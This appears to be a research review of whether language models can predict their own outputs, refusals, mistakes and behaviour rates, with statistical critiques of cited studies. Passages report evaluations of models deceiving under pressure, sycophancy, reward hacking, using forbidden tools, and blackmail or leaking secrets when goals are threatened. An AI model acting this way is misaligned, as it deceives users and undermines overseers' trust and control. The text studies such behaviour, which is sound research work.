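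In 94.2% of comparisons across 1,000 questions, an accurate description scored better than one that left out some possibilities or details. The score therefore detects fairly small omissions, although it doesn't give a simple error in percentage points.

Kirchhof and colleagues found that even advanced reasoning models of the time struggled to describe their own range of answers when asked directly. The models described it faithfully when they were first given a set of their own sampled answers to summarise, which suggests that summarising wasn't the main difficulty. But another model could read the same samples, so this success isn't evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues' definition of privileged access would require a model to describe the probabilities of its answers more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation.

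Training can also make stated and sampled odds agree by changing the model's choices. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes a way to train a model to make choices with the probabilities stated in the prompt. If the training works, a model told to choose A 70% of the time could correctly predict its own odds by repeating the number in the prompt. Any other model that knew about the training could make the same prediction from the prompt.

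## Predicting long answers and choices made after reasoning

Most of the answers in these experiments were a single word, number or option letter. It is harder for a model to predict a detail of a 500-word story, or a decision it will reach only after a page of reasoning, because it has more to work out in advance and more random draws could change the result. Either problem could explain a wrong prediction.

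### Simulating an answer without writing it

If models predict their own answers by simulating themselves, as Binder and colleagues suggest, the network has to compute both the answer and the requested property of that answer before it outputs anything.

Predicting an answer in advance is feasible when the answer is one token long. A network has a fixed number of layers that process the text one after another, and one pass through all of them gives the probabilities for one token. If the middle layers compute the answer "Togo", later layers can still pick out the "o" in the same pass.

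A model needs several hundred passes to write a 500-word story, and each pass depends on the tokens it has already chosen. To predict the name of a character who first appears in the third sentence, the model would have to do the work of dozens of passes in a single pass. If models rely on self-simulation, their accuracy should fall as the relevant detail moves further from the start of the answer. The trained GPT-4o fits this pattern. It predicted the first word of its answer with 63% accuracy and the third with 9%, although a third word is also harder for anyone to guess.

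### Failures on stories, lengths and reviews

In Binder and colleagues' early experiments, most models failed to beat the baseline when predicting features of their longer answers. One task was to predict the main character's full name in a story of about 500 words about a detective in a small town. Another was to predict whether a short paragraph on photosynthesis would be 1 to 10 words long, 11 to 20, or more than 20. In a third, the model had to review a named film with either strong approval or strong disapproval, and predict which it would express.

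Binder and colleagues think these properties require the network to simulate too many tokens in one pass, but the evidence is thin. They give no scores for these properties, and some of the baselines may have been almost impossible to beat. Nearly any paragraph about photosynthesis has more than 20 words, so always replying "more than 20" to such prompts would almost never be wrong. The models also failed to predict whether their answer to a multiple-choice question would be correct, even though that answer is only one letter long.

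Dong, Zhou and colleagues (*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, 2025) tested length without such coarse categories. They asked small open-weight models to estimate how many tokens their answer would have, then compared the estimates with the lengths of answers the models produced separately by greedy decoding. The score was a rank correlation, which depends only on whether the model gives higher estimates for longer answers, so a model that is bad at counting tokens could still do well. Models without instruction training scored close to zero even with worked examples, and instruction-trained models did only slightly better.

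Randomness can't explain much of this, since greedy decoding removes nearly all randomness. The models also seem to have had useful information about answer length before they began to write, because probes (small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations) predicted length far better than the models did. But the gap may partly reflect training, since the probes, unlike the models, had learned from many examples of answer lengths.

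### How randomness builds up over a long answer

The rival explanation for failures on long answers is that they give the random draw more chances to change the outcome. Suppose an answer has ten independent branch points, and at each one the model goes the usual way 90% of the time. The probability that it goes the usual way every time is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A predictor given the exact value of every probability could therefore predict the whole path only 35% of the time, but most properties don't depend on the whole path.

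| What the model must predict | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| The exact path through all ten branch points | 35% |
| The exact path through the first three | 73% |
| The direction taken at one branch point | 90% |
| Whether at least seven of the ten go the usual way | 99% |

The sentiment of a film review, for example, may be nearly certain even when its exact wording is almost impossible to predict.

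In real answers, branch points depend on one another, and some matter more than others. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured their effect in two small models that reason before answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers took the text a model produced by greedy decoding, sampled hundreds of alternative continuations from successive points in it, and recorded each final answer. The odds of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly through most of the text and changed sharply at only a few places. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses the term "forking tokens" for tokens whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. If other long answers behave similarly, a property of the answer may depend on only a handful of the hundreds of tokens sampled.

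Answer length also depended mostly on the prompt in the two small models that Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested in *Robust Length Prediction*. Each model answered each prompt 16 times. On average, an answer's length differed from the median for its prompt by 43 tokens for Qwen and 37 for Llama. Guessing the same length for every prompt missed those medians by an average of 132 tokens for Qwen and 95 for Llama. Sampling therefore can't explain why a model would predict its answer's length in tokens no better than a constant guess.

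Binder and colleagues scored their models at temperature zero, where only small numerical differences can change the output, although the chance of a change grows with length. At the rate of 0.66% per token that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, a 650-token story has about a 99% chance of changing somewhere. But if the detective's name comes 20 tokens in, the chance of a change before it is only about 12%, and many such changes would not affect the name. Sampling is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the models failed to predict the name.

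The branching arithmetic also applies to errors in self-simulation. If a network could predict each of its next ten choices with 90% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time, even if the answer never varied. A low score on long answers could therefore come from variation in the answers or from errors in self-simulation.

### How to separate the two explanations

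A researcher could separate the effect of answer length from that of the sampling ceiling by estimating the ceiling for each long prompt, then comparing self-predictions for answers of different lengths but the same ceiling.

If randomness is the cause, accuracy should follow the ceiling. A character's name that is the same in 90% of stories should be about as easy to predict as a one-word answer that is the same 90% of the time. If the cause is a limit on how much the network can simulate in one pass, the name should be harder to predict than the one-word answer, even though the ceiling is the same. Accuracy should also fall when the name depends on a choice made later in the story. The researcher could locate that choice by resampling from successive points, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

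Different prompts would need to produce different names, so that the most-common-answer baseline would be low while the ceiling stayed high. If a model calls nearly all its detectives Sarah, it could predict the name from this habit without simulating a story, and so could any other model given information about the habit. Neither Binder and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report this comparison.

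### Predicting a later word

Naphade and colleagues used Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks they published in March 2026, to test predictions that reach further ahead. In two of the tasks, a model predicts its own output. In the other two, it works backwards, for example from a text to the prompt that produced it. None of the models had special training.

In the k-th word task, a model predicts the word at a given position in its answer to a creative writing prompt. The model answers at temperature zero, and its prediction must match the word exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

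These scores look much better than the trained GPT-4o's 9% on third words, but they may come largely from predicting first words. The position ranges from 1 to 10 according to the main text, but from 1 to 3 according to the appendix. If the range is 1 to 3, a model that got 90% of first words, 50% of second words and 25% of third words would average 55%. Naphade and colleagues don't give separate scores for each position or a baseline for always guessing common words. Their prompt also uses "The" as its example reply, which is a likely first word for a story. The results are therefore weak evidence that models can anticipate words far beyond the start of an answer.

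### Predicting a decision before reasoning about it

The other prediction task uses 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, A and B. Naphade and colleagues collect three sets of probabilities from the same model:

- For the reference, the model reasons step by step and then states its probabilities of taking A and B. The researchers average these over ten runs.
- For the prediction, the prompt tells the model that it is about to reason through the dilemma, and asks what probabilities its "future self" will give. The model must reply without reasoning, and the researchers again average ten runs.
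- For the immediate answer, the model states its probabilities straight away, with no mention of a future self.

The reference is an average of stated odds, so it doesn't measure how often the model would actually choose A. Stated odds and actual choices can be very different, as they were in GPT-4o's coin flips. A model could therefore predict the odds it will later state perfectly and still be wrong about how often it would choose A.

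Naphade and colleagues measure how far each set of odds is from the reference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the reference and r is the set of odds being compared with it,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) = p_A \ln\frac{p_A}{r_A} + p_B \ln\frac{p_B}{r_B}$$

The divergence is zero when the odds are identical and grows as they differ more. The table lists the divergence for several possible replies when the model's average after reasoning is 70% for A.

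| Stated probability of A | KL divergence from 70% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.78 |

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions had a much lower average divergence than the immediate answers. Naphade and colleagues ran the comparison at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. They conclude that the result "definitively shows" that models have internal access to how they will behave after reasoning.

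### How much ten runs can show

The average of ten runs is only a rough reference for the model's true odds, and it gets rougher the more the runs disagree. In the worst case, every run ends with nearly all the probability on one option, A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. The standard error of the average is then about 14 points, and halving it would take 40 runs per dilemma. With ten runs, even a model that predicted its true odds exactly would have an average divergence of about 0.05, more than twice the 0.02 in the table for a prediction that is ten points off. The error is much smaller if the runs all end with similar odds.

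This noise doesn't favour the predictions over the immediate answers, though. If p′ is the prediction and p* the immediate answer, the prediction's advantage on one dilemma is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = p_A \ln\frac{p'_A}{p^*_A} + p_B \ln\frac{p'_B}{p^*_B}$$

Chance errors in the reference probabilities cancel out on average because the probabilities appear only as weights. Ten runs are too few to judge GPT-5.2's prediction on a single dilemma, but these errors are unlikely to explain a large advantage averaged over many dilemmas.

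A more serious problem could arise with other models, because the appendix gives temperature zero as the default and doesn't mention an exception for this task. At that setting, ten runs would largely repeat one another, so their average wouldn't show how much the model's decision varies in ordinary use.

### Does beating the immediate answer show self-knowledge?

GPT-5.2's predictions could have beaten its immediate answers just by being more cautious. In the table, a reply of 50% scores far better than one of 99%, even though 99% favours the right action. If the model answers dilemmas confidently but gives probabilities closer to 50% when predicting its later choices, its divergence will fall even if it knows nothing about how it reasons. Naphade and colleagues could test this by moving each immediate answer part of the way towards 50% and checking whether the predictions still did better.

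Another possibility is that reasoning tends to change different models' answers in the same direction. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between honesty and deception. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's work, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise. Models from several families recommended honesty more often after reasoning than when they had to answer immediately, and longer reasoning generally went with more honest recommendations. A predictor could use this tendency to improve on a model's immediate answer as a guide to its answer after reasoning, without any information specific to that model.

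Yuan and colleagues also found that asking a model to reason could lead it to the honest answer before it had written any reasoning. The prediction prompt in Introspect-Bench mentions a "detailed, step-by-step" process, so it may have a similar effect. If so, the prompt would shift GPT-5.2's answer to the dilemma closer to its later one without GPT-5.2 predicting anything about itself.

General tendencies wouldn't fully explain how reasoning changes a model's choices, because it affected different models on different dilemmas. Yuan and colleagues listed the scenarios in which each model switched from deception to honesty after reasoning. For an average pair of models, only 17% of the scenarios on either list were on both. A model that could predict on which dilemmas reasoning would change its choice would therefore know something about itself beyond the general tendency. Researchers could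 check this by using Blandfort and Pawar's control and asking the model what "capable AI agents in general" would decide after reasoning. If those answers matched the model's own later odds as well as its predictions about itself did, the result would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

Some reasoned decisions are hard to predict even from the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash the reasoning of a Gemma model, cut off just before it revealed its decision. In a sample with equal numbers of honest and deceptive decisions, Gemini correctly identified about 97% of the honest ones but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. Chance may explain part of the difficulty, since recommendations to deceive were also much more likely to change when the researchers resampled the reasoning.

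Other decisions seem to form early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. A model could in principle predict such a decision without simulating its reasoning, so GPT-5.2's result doesn't show that it can simulate its reasoning. The result is also compatible with the failures on long stories, because a decision can be predictable even when the text isn't, if most lines of reasoning lead to that decision.

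### The comparison with other models

Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is moderate evidence of an advantage, but it doesn't show what caused it.

Naphade and colleagues' comparison is much easier for a model to pass than Binder and colleagues' test because the other models were untrained. They also compare each model with an average of other models, so a model that scored 60% at predicting itself would beat an average of 50% even if the best of the other models scored 62%.

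The choice of dilemmas probably adds to the advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, combining different moral conflicts, relationships, settings and complications. Three models judged each one, and Naphade and colleagues kept only the 196 on which the judges strongly disagreed. This prevents a model from succeeding by giving an answer that every model would give. But an outside model that reports its own preference will do badly on these dilemmas, while a model that does the same when predicting itself may do well. Two of the three judges were also among the models tested.

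In a separate analysis, Naphade and colleagues account for differences in general ability by adjusting each score for how well the predictor does on all models and how easy the target is for all predictors to predict. This keeps a strong predictor or an easy target from creating a false advantage. But the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of resemblance.

In an earlier test from the Situational Awareness Dataset, models had to predict which of two decision rules they would follow when both fit a scenario equally well. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, every model tested scored only slightly above chance.

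### Looking for the mechanism

Naphade and colleagues also studied how the ability might arise, using two open-weight Qwen models. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use a randomly assigned word as the first or second word of each answer. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although the training included no such questions. The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary training can produce introspection. But the model may have learned only to produce the assigned word whenever the prompt contains the original question, regardless of the rest of the prompt. The test made the assigned word easier to produce by restricting replies to the 50 words used in training.

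Naphade and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-32B to investigate why a prompt for a prediction leads to different odds from a prompt for an immediate answer. They used the logit lens, a method that converts each layer's intermediate output into scores for the next token. They tracked the difference between the scores for A and B under each prompt, and found that these differences diverged at layer 60, near the end of the network.

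Attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the current one, differed between the two prompts at that layer. The last token gave 0.059 of its attention to itself with the immediate prompt, compared with 0.008 with the prediction prompt. Attention was also consistently more spread out across the text with the prediction prompt for the different dilemmas.

To test whether the difference in attention mattered, the researchers replaced the attention pattern from the immediate prompt with the one from the prediction prompt and left the rest of the computation alone. This reproduced 23.9% of the prediction prompt's effect on the difference between the scores for A and B. This figure comes from one sample dilemma, and the share may differ for others.

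The swap is good evidence that attention at layer 60 helps cause the difference between the two replies, but about three quarters of the shift came from something else. The experiment also doesn't show whether the part due to attention made the prediction more accurate. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that spreading attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would.

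The spread may also arise simply because the prediction prompt is several sentences longer than the immediate one, so attention is divided among more tokens. A useful control would be a prompt of the same length asking what a different model would decide. If it produced the same spread and the same shift, the mechanism would not be specific to the model predicting itself.

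## Predicting refusals and mistakes

Researchers can ask a model yes-or-no questions about whether it will refuse a request or whether its answer will be correct, but scoring the predictions is harder. Models often refuse only part of a request, and whether an answer is correct depends on the facts as well as on the model.

### Will the model refuse?

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B on 300 requests about ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests ranged from harmless and educational to clearly harmful. Each came in three wordings, giving 900 predictions per model (1,070 for Llama, which received some extra wordings).

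In the prediction prompt, Gondil quoted the request and asked the model whether it would refuse, how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and how harmful the request was. Gondil then sent the request alone in a fresh conversation. An automated classifier labelled the response as a full refusal, a partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Full and partial refusals both counted as refusals.

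Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted whether it would answer or refuse in 95.7% of cases, Sonnet 4 in 93.0%, GPT-5.2 in 88.9% and Llama in 80.0%. Gondil's other figures imply that Sonnet 4 answered about 74% of the requests and GPT-5.2 about 60%, so both clearly beat the baseline of always predicting an answer.

These scores depend heavily on the definition of a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%. The prompt was only "Will you refuse to answer this request?", so there was no clearly correct reply for a model that would decline one part and help with the rest.

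Gondil didn't ask the models to predict one another's refusals. Most chatbots refuse to help build a bomb and agree to explain how vaccines work, so another model might have predicted a model's refusals nearly as well as the model itself did.

### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy combines how well a model distinguishes the requests it will refuse from those it will answer with how readily it predicts a refusal. Gondil separates the two with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception. It starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of refused requests for which the model predicted a refusal, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of answered requests for which it did. Sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion c, which measures bias, are

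$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the two groups apart, and a negative c means it leans towards predicting refusal.

The table shows three made-up models that each refuse 100 requests and answer 300.

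| Model | Refusals it predicted (of 100) | False alarms (of 300) | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 90 | 30 | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| Leans towards predicting refusal | 98 | 90 | 2.58 | −0.76 | 77% |
| Leans towards predicting an answer | 70 | 6 | 2.58 | +0.76 | 91% |

All three distinguish the two groups about equally well, but their accuracy differs by up to 14 points. The bias towards predicting refusal lowers accuracy because most requests get an answer.

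Gondil's results follow the same pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama was much less accurate than GPT-5.2 despite its higher sensitivity, because it often predicted a refusal and then answered. Random sampling can't easily explain such a one-sided error. If sampling were the cause, a model that knew its tendencies would also often predict an answer and then refuse.

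Llama's figures are slightly inconsistent, though. Its d′ and c imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, but it wrongly predicted a refusal about 31% of the time on the requests it consistently answered. At that rate, its d′ would be closer to 3.0.

### Requests that a model sometimes refuses

If a model refuses a request half the time, the sampling ceiling is 50%, so errors should cluster on such requests even if the model's estimate of its own refusal rate is exact. Gondil found that accuracy did fall on requests with mixed outcomes. The table groups the requests by how many of the three wordings the model refused. Llama's groups are approximate because of its extra wordings.

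| Wordings refused | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| One | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Two | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| All three | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Gondil attributes the drop to uncertainty in the models' decisions, not to a failure of introspection. The data can't establish this, because each model apparently responded to each wording only once. If a model refuses one wording of three, it may have a one-in-three chance of refusing any of them, which would limit the expected accuracy of predictions to 67%. Or it may always refuse that wording and always answer the other two, which would make 100% accuracy possible. Gondil also doesn't report the temperature, so it isn't clear how much random variation to expect.

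GPT-5.2 gave mixed outcomes on 75 requests, which account for roughly 73 of its 100 errors. Sampling could explain almost three quarters of its errors or almost none, depending on which of the two readings is right. On their own mixed requests, the Claude models scored above the 67% a model would get by making the same best guess for all three wordings. This suggests that they could partly tell which wording they would refuse, but each had only 32 to 38 such requests.

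Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But with three responses per request, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, none of which is in that range. A request that a model refuses half the time would give three identical outcomes a quarter of the time, and a rate of 33% or 67% otherwise. A researcher would have to send each wording many times to find the borderline requests.

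Errors are easier to interpret when the outcome was the same for every wording of a request. More than half of Sonnet 4's 63 errors came from requests that it answered in all three wordings. A model that could predict its own behaviour well would rarely predict a refusal for these requests, so most of these errors are misjudgements. Many involved requests that Gondil had labelled "borderline" in advance. The models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests, but Sonnet 4 predicted its behaviour wrongly on 9.0% of them.

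Confidence ratings give another clue, because a model that knows an outcome is uncertain can say so. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of those, which leaves about 80% for the rest. GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 87% of its predictions, but was right on only 89.8% of them, hardly better than its overall accuracy. Since 80% of its errors came with full confidence, at least 50 or so of the errors on mixed requests must have done so too. If those outcomes were random, GPT-5.2 was wrong to be certain, and if they were settled, it predicted the wrong one. (A request with odds of 90% to 10% is an exception, since high confidence is reasonable and chance alone gives a mixed result about a quarter of the time.)

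Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals vary when the wording stays the same. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. On average, the most common label covered 93% to 96% of the five responses, which is a rough estimate of the sampling ceiling. Using only five responses raises this estimate, but the labelling model sometimes gave different labels to identical responses, which lowers it.

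If GPT-5.2 and Llama each had a ceiling of about 95% on Gondil's requests, sampling would account for about 5 of the 11 points GPT-5.2 lost and about 5 of the 20 Llama lost. These are loose estimates, since Larsen's models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters and all his requests were harmful. Stability also varied by topic. For one Llama model, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm requests.

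In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their refusal rules for 45 categories of harm, instead of asking about single requests. Behaviour matched the stated rules 80% of the time for o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, though o4-mini's rules for 13 categories were too vague to test. Mittal used temperature zero and took the majority of three responses, so sampling explains very little of the gap. Much of it came from reworded harmful requests, which GPT-4.1 refused 23% of the time, compared with 67% for the originals. But Llama's stated rule was to always refuse in 36 of the 45 categories, and it refused only 56% of the original requests.

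### Word associations, refusals and difficulty

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) gave 15 models three kinds of self-prediction test. o4-mini had the best average score, 73%, and only two other models scored above two thirds. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

In the association test, a model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In another session, it saw a set of options and had to say which of them it had listed. The best score was 63%, again by o4-mini. Most of the options were not in the models' lists, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored more than 50%. The baseline that Ezra and colleagues use, 50% for guessing, is therefore too low. The models claimed to have listed far more of the options than they had.

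The refusal test used about 1,000 questions, some harmful. Each model predicted whether it would provide an answer, responded in a separate session, and then judged in a third whether its response had provided one. A wrong judgement in the last step could make a correct prediction look wrong. Nearly all models erred mostly by predicting that they would not answer when, by their own later judgement, they did. Llama 405B and Sonnet 4 had the same bias in Gondil's test.

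Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32% on refusals. Random guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so a lack of self-knowledge alone can't explain this result. Other causes could be a systematic bias or replies in the wrong format, which Ezra and colleagues count as errors.

In the difficulty test, a model saw four multiple-choice questions and their answers and ranked the questions by how hard they would be for it. In the true ranking, questions the model answered correctly counted as easier than those it got wrong, and questions with shorter responses counted as easier than those with longer ones. The score was the share of pairs the model put in the right order. Larger models scored about 70% and smaller ones about 60%. Models that reason before answering averaged 68.3%, and comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%.

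Larger models had a clear advantage only on the difficulty test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model on other benchmarks, averaged 50% across the three tests, while the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%. Ezra and colleagues conclude that self-prediction doesn't consistently improve with size or capability. But more capable models did tend to score higher. The correlation between general ability and average score was 0.59, which is fairly strong for 15 models.

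None of the tests measured how much a model's behaviour varied between runs. Ezra and colleagues argue that ranking by difficulty should be feasible because response lengths differed a lot between the four questions, but the ceiling on accuracy depends on how much the length varies when the model answers the same question again. If two questions usually get responses of similar length, which one gets the longer response may be close to random.

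### Why predicting a mistake is different

A model needs only information about its own behaviour to predict whether it will refuse, but to predict whether its answer will be correct, it also needs the right answer, or at least an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%. The best prediction is that its answer will be wrong, which is true 60% of the time. A model could estimate these odds exactly but treat Sydney as the correct answer. It would then predict that it will answer correctly, and that prediction would be right only 40% of the time, even though the model had made no mistake about its own behaviour.

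An outsider can also predict a model's mistakes without knowing much about the model. Obscure questions are hard for nearly every model, so a predictor that recognises an obscure question will often be right to expect a wrong answer, whichever model is answering.

Research on this question largely goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which studied two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct after seeing it. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers.

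To train a model to estimate P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The target was therefore the model's success rate on each question. The model gave its estimate through an extra output added to the network rather than in words.

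For a model with 52 billion parameters, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. This is the probability that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher estimate than one it usually gets wrong, and guessing would give 0.5. Adding an article with the answer to the prompt raised the estimate, P(IK), from 18% to 78% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013. The estimates were less reliable on other kinds of task. When the model was trained on trivia alone, their AUROC was 0.606 on a task that involved predicting the last word of a passage.

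A high success rate doesn't always mean that a model knows something. Kadavath and colleagues mention a request to name a composite number (one that isn't prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time.

They also checked whether P(IK) measured only how hard a question was for models in general, by comparing two models of the same design and similar ability that were trained on different data. On questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 46% and the second's was 41%. On questions that only the second got right, the first averaged 41% and the second 48%. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right, but only by about 6 points, so most of what P(IK) captured was common to both.

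### Does a model know its own mistakes best?

Later work found no advantage for a model predicting its own mistakes. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. From the question alone, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about the same. Because neither model clearly beat this baseline, their similar accuracy is weak evidence that they had equal information.

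When the predictors also saw Llama's response, Qwen was better than Llama at judging it, even though Llama had written it. Xiao and colleagues attribute this advantage to Qwen answering more of the questions correctly itself.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model's own internal activity is better than another model's for predicting its mistakes, but that this advantage is hidden when both models find the same questions hard. They trained probes on three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict, from a model's activity before it answered, whether it would be right. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activity on the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activity gave no reliable advantage.

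The models matched in whether they answered correctly on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so activity in Gemma that predicts its own success usually predicts Llama's too. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes on a model's own activity now did better on factual questions for all three models, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

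The factual advantage was statistically significant but small. In a version of the comparison that also included a larger Qwen model, the reported differences imply that probes on the three smaller models' own activity had an average AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Even a probe on a model's own activity was thus little better than chance at predicting whether that model would be the one to succeed.

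Testing only on disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If something in Gemma's activity indicates that Gemma will succeed, the probe will have learned to predict that Llama will succeed too, but on these questions Llama always fails when Gemma succeeds. The gap is evidence that each model's activity contains information specific to that model, but this information would help less in ordinary use than the gap suggests, because the models usually succeed or fail on the same questions.

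The information is probably about which facts each model has learned. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which Ashuach and colleagues consider consistent with the model retrieving a fact from memory. When they reduced the factual questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be familiarity with names such as "Lloyd Webber".

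The three models always took the most probable token, so random sampling explains almost none of the probes' errors. Near ties could still explain some of them, since similar models may often disagree when a right and a wrong answer are almost equally probable.

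## Predicting how often it will behave in a certain way

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually cares more about how often it will lie, break a rule or give in to a user than about any single answer. Predictions of these rates also depend less on chance in individual samples. Blandfort and Pawar tested such predictions on a wide range of behaviours and found that models' predictions about themselves were weak, and no more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general.

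### How the test works

The study uses nine evaluations, each a collection of test situations for one kind of behaviour.

| Evaluation | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees |
| Capability | Answering multiple-choice questions correctly |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an option it believes is wrong because it earns more points |
| DiscrimEval | Deciding differently about people of different ages, sexes or races |
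| MASK | Asserting something it doesn't believe when under pressure |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure |
| τ² policy | Making a booking change that an airline's rules forbid |
| τ² transfer | Handing a customer over to a human agent |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when its goals are under threat |

Each evaluation divides its situations into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is one academic subject, and its rate is the share of correct answers in that subject that the model abandons. The model predicts the rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means the measured rates rise in a straight line with the predictions, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The score therefore measures whether the model predicts higher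 rates for the conditions where it misbehaves more often, not whether it gets the overall level right. A model that predicts the same percentage for every condition scores 0.

The study covers twelve entries from six companies. Six are small or medium-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six come from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning.

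Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts and settings on one part of each evaluation and then kept them fixed. The exception was agentic misalignment, which had no tuning part, so they took its settings from the other eight evaluations. Before scoring any predictions on the remaining data, they wrote down thirteen expected outcomes. Nine held, one partly held and three failed. This procedure makes it unlikely that the main results come from picking prompts that happened to support them.

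### The noise ceiling

The measured rates are estimates. If a model has a 50% chance of giving in on each question, whatever the subject, 20 questions per subject will still produce rates from about 30% to 70%. Nobody could predict those differences, because they are due to chance.

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor, one that knew every true rate, could expect with the measured rates. With n samples per condition, it is roughly

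$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \overline{q(1-q)}/n}}$$

Here q is the true rate in a condition, Var(q) is the variance of the true rates, and the last term is the average variance that sampling adds.

Suppose the true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the average of q(1 − q) is 0.25 − 0.0225, or 0.2275. With 10 samples per condition, sampling adds a variance of 0.02275, slightly more than the true rates' own variance, so the ceiling is about 0.71. With 50 samples, sampling adds only 0.00455, and the ceiling rises to about 0.91.

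In practice the true rates are unknown. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling with a parametric bootstrap, a simulation that treats the measured rates as if they were the true ones:

1. For each condition, they take the measured rate and the number of samples, for example 14 out of 20, or 70%.
2. They simulate new outcomes, each with a 70% chance of showing the behaviour, and calculate a new rate. Doing this twice for every condition gives two full sets of simulated rates.
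3. They calculate the correlation between the two sets.
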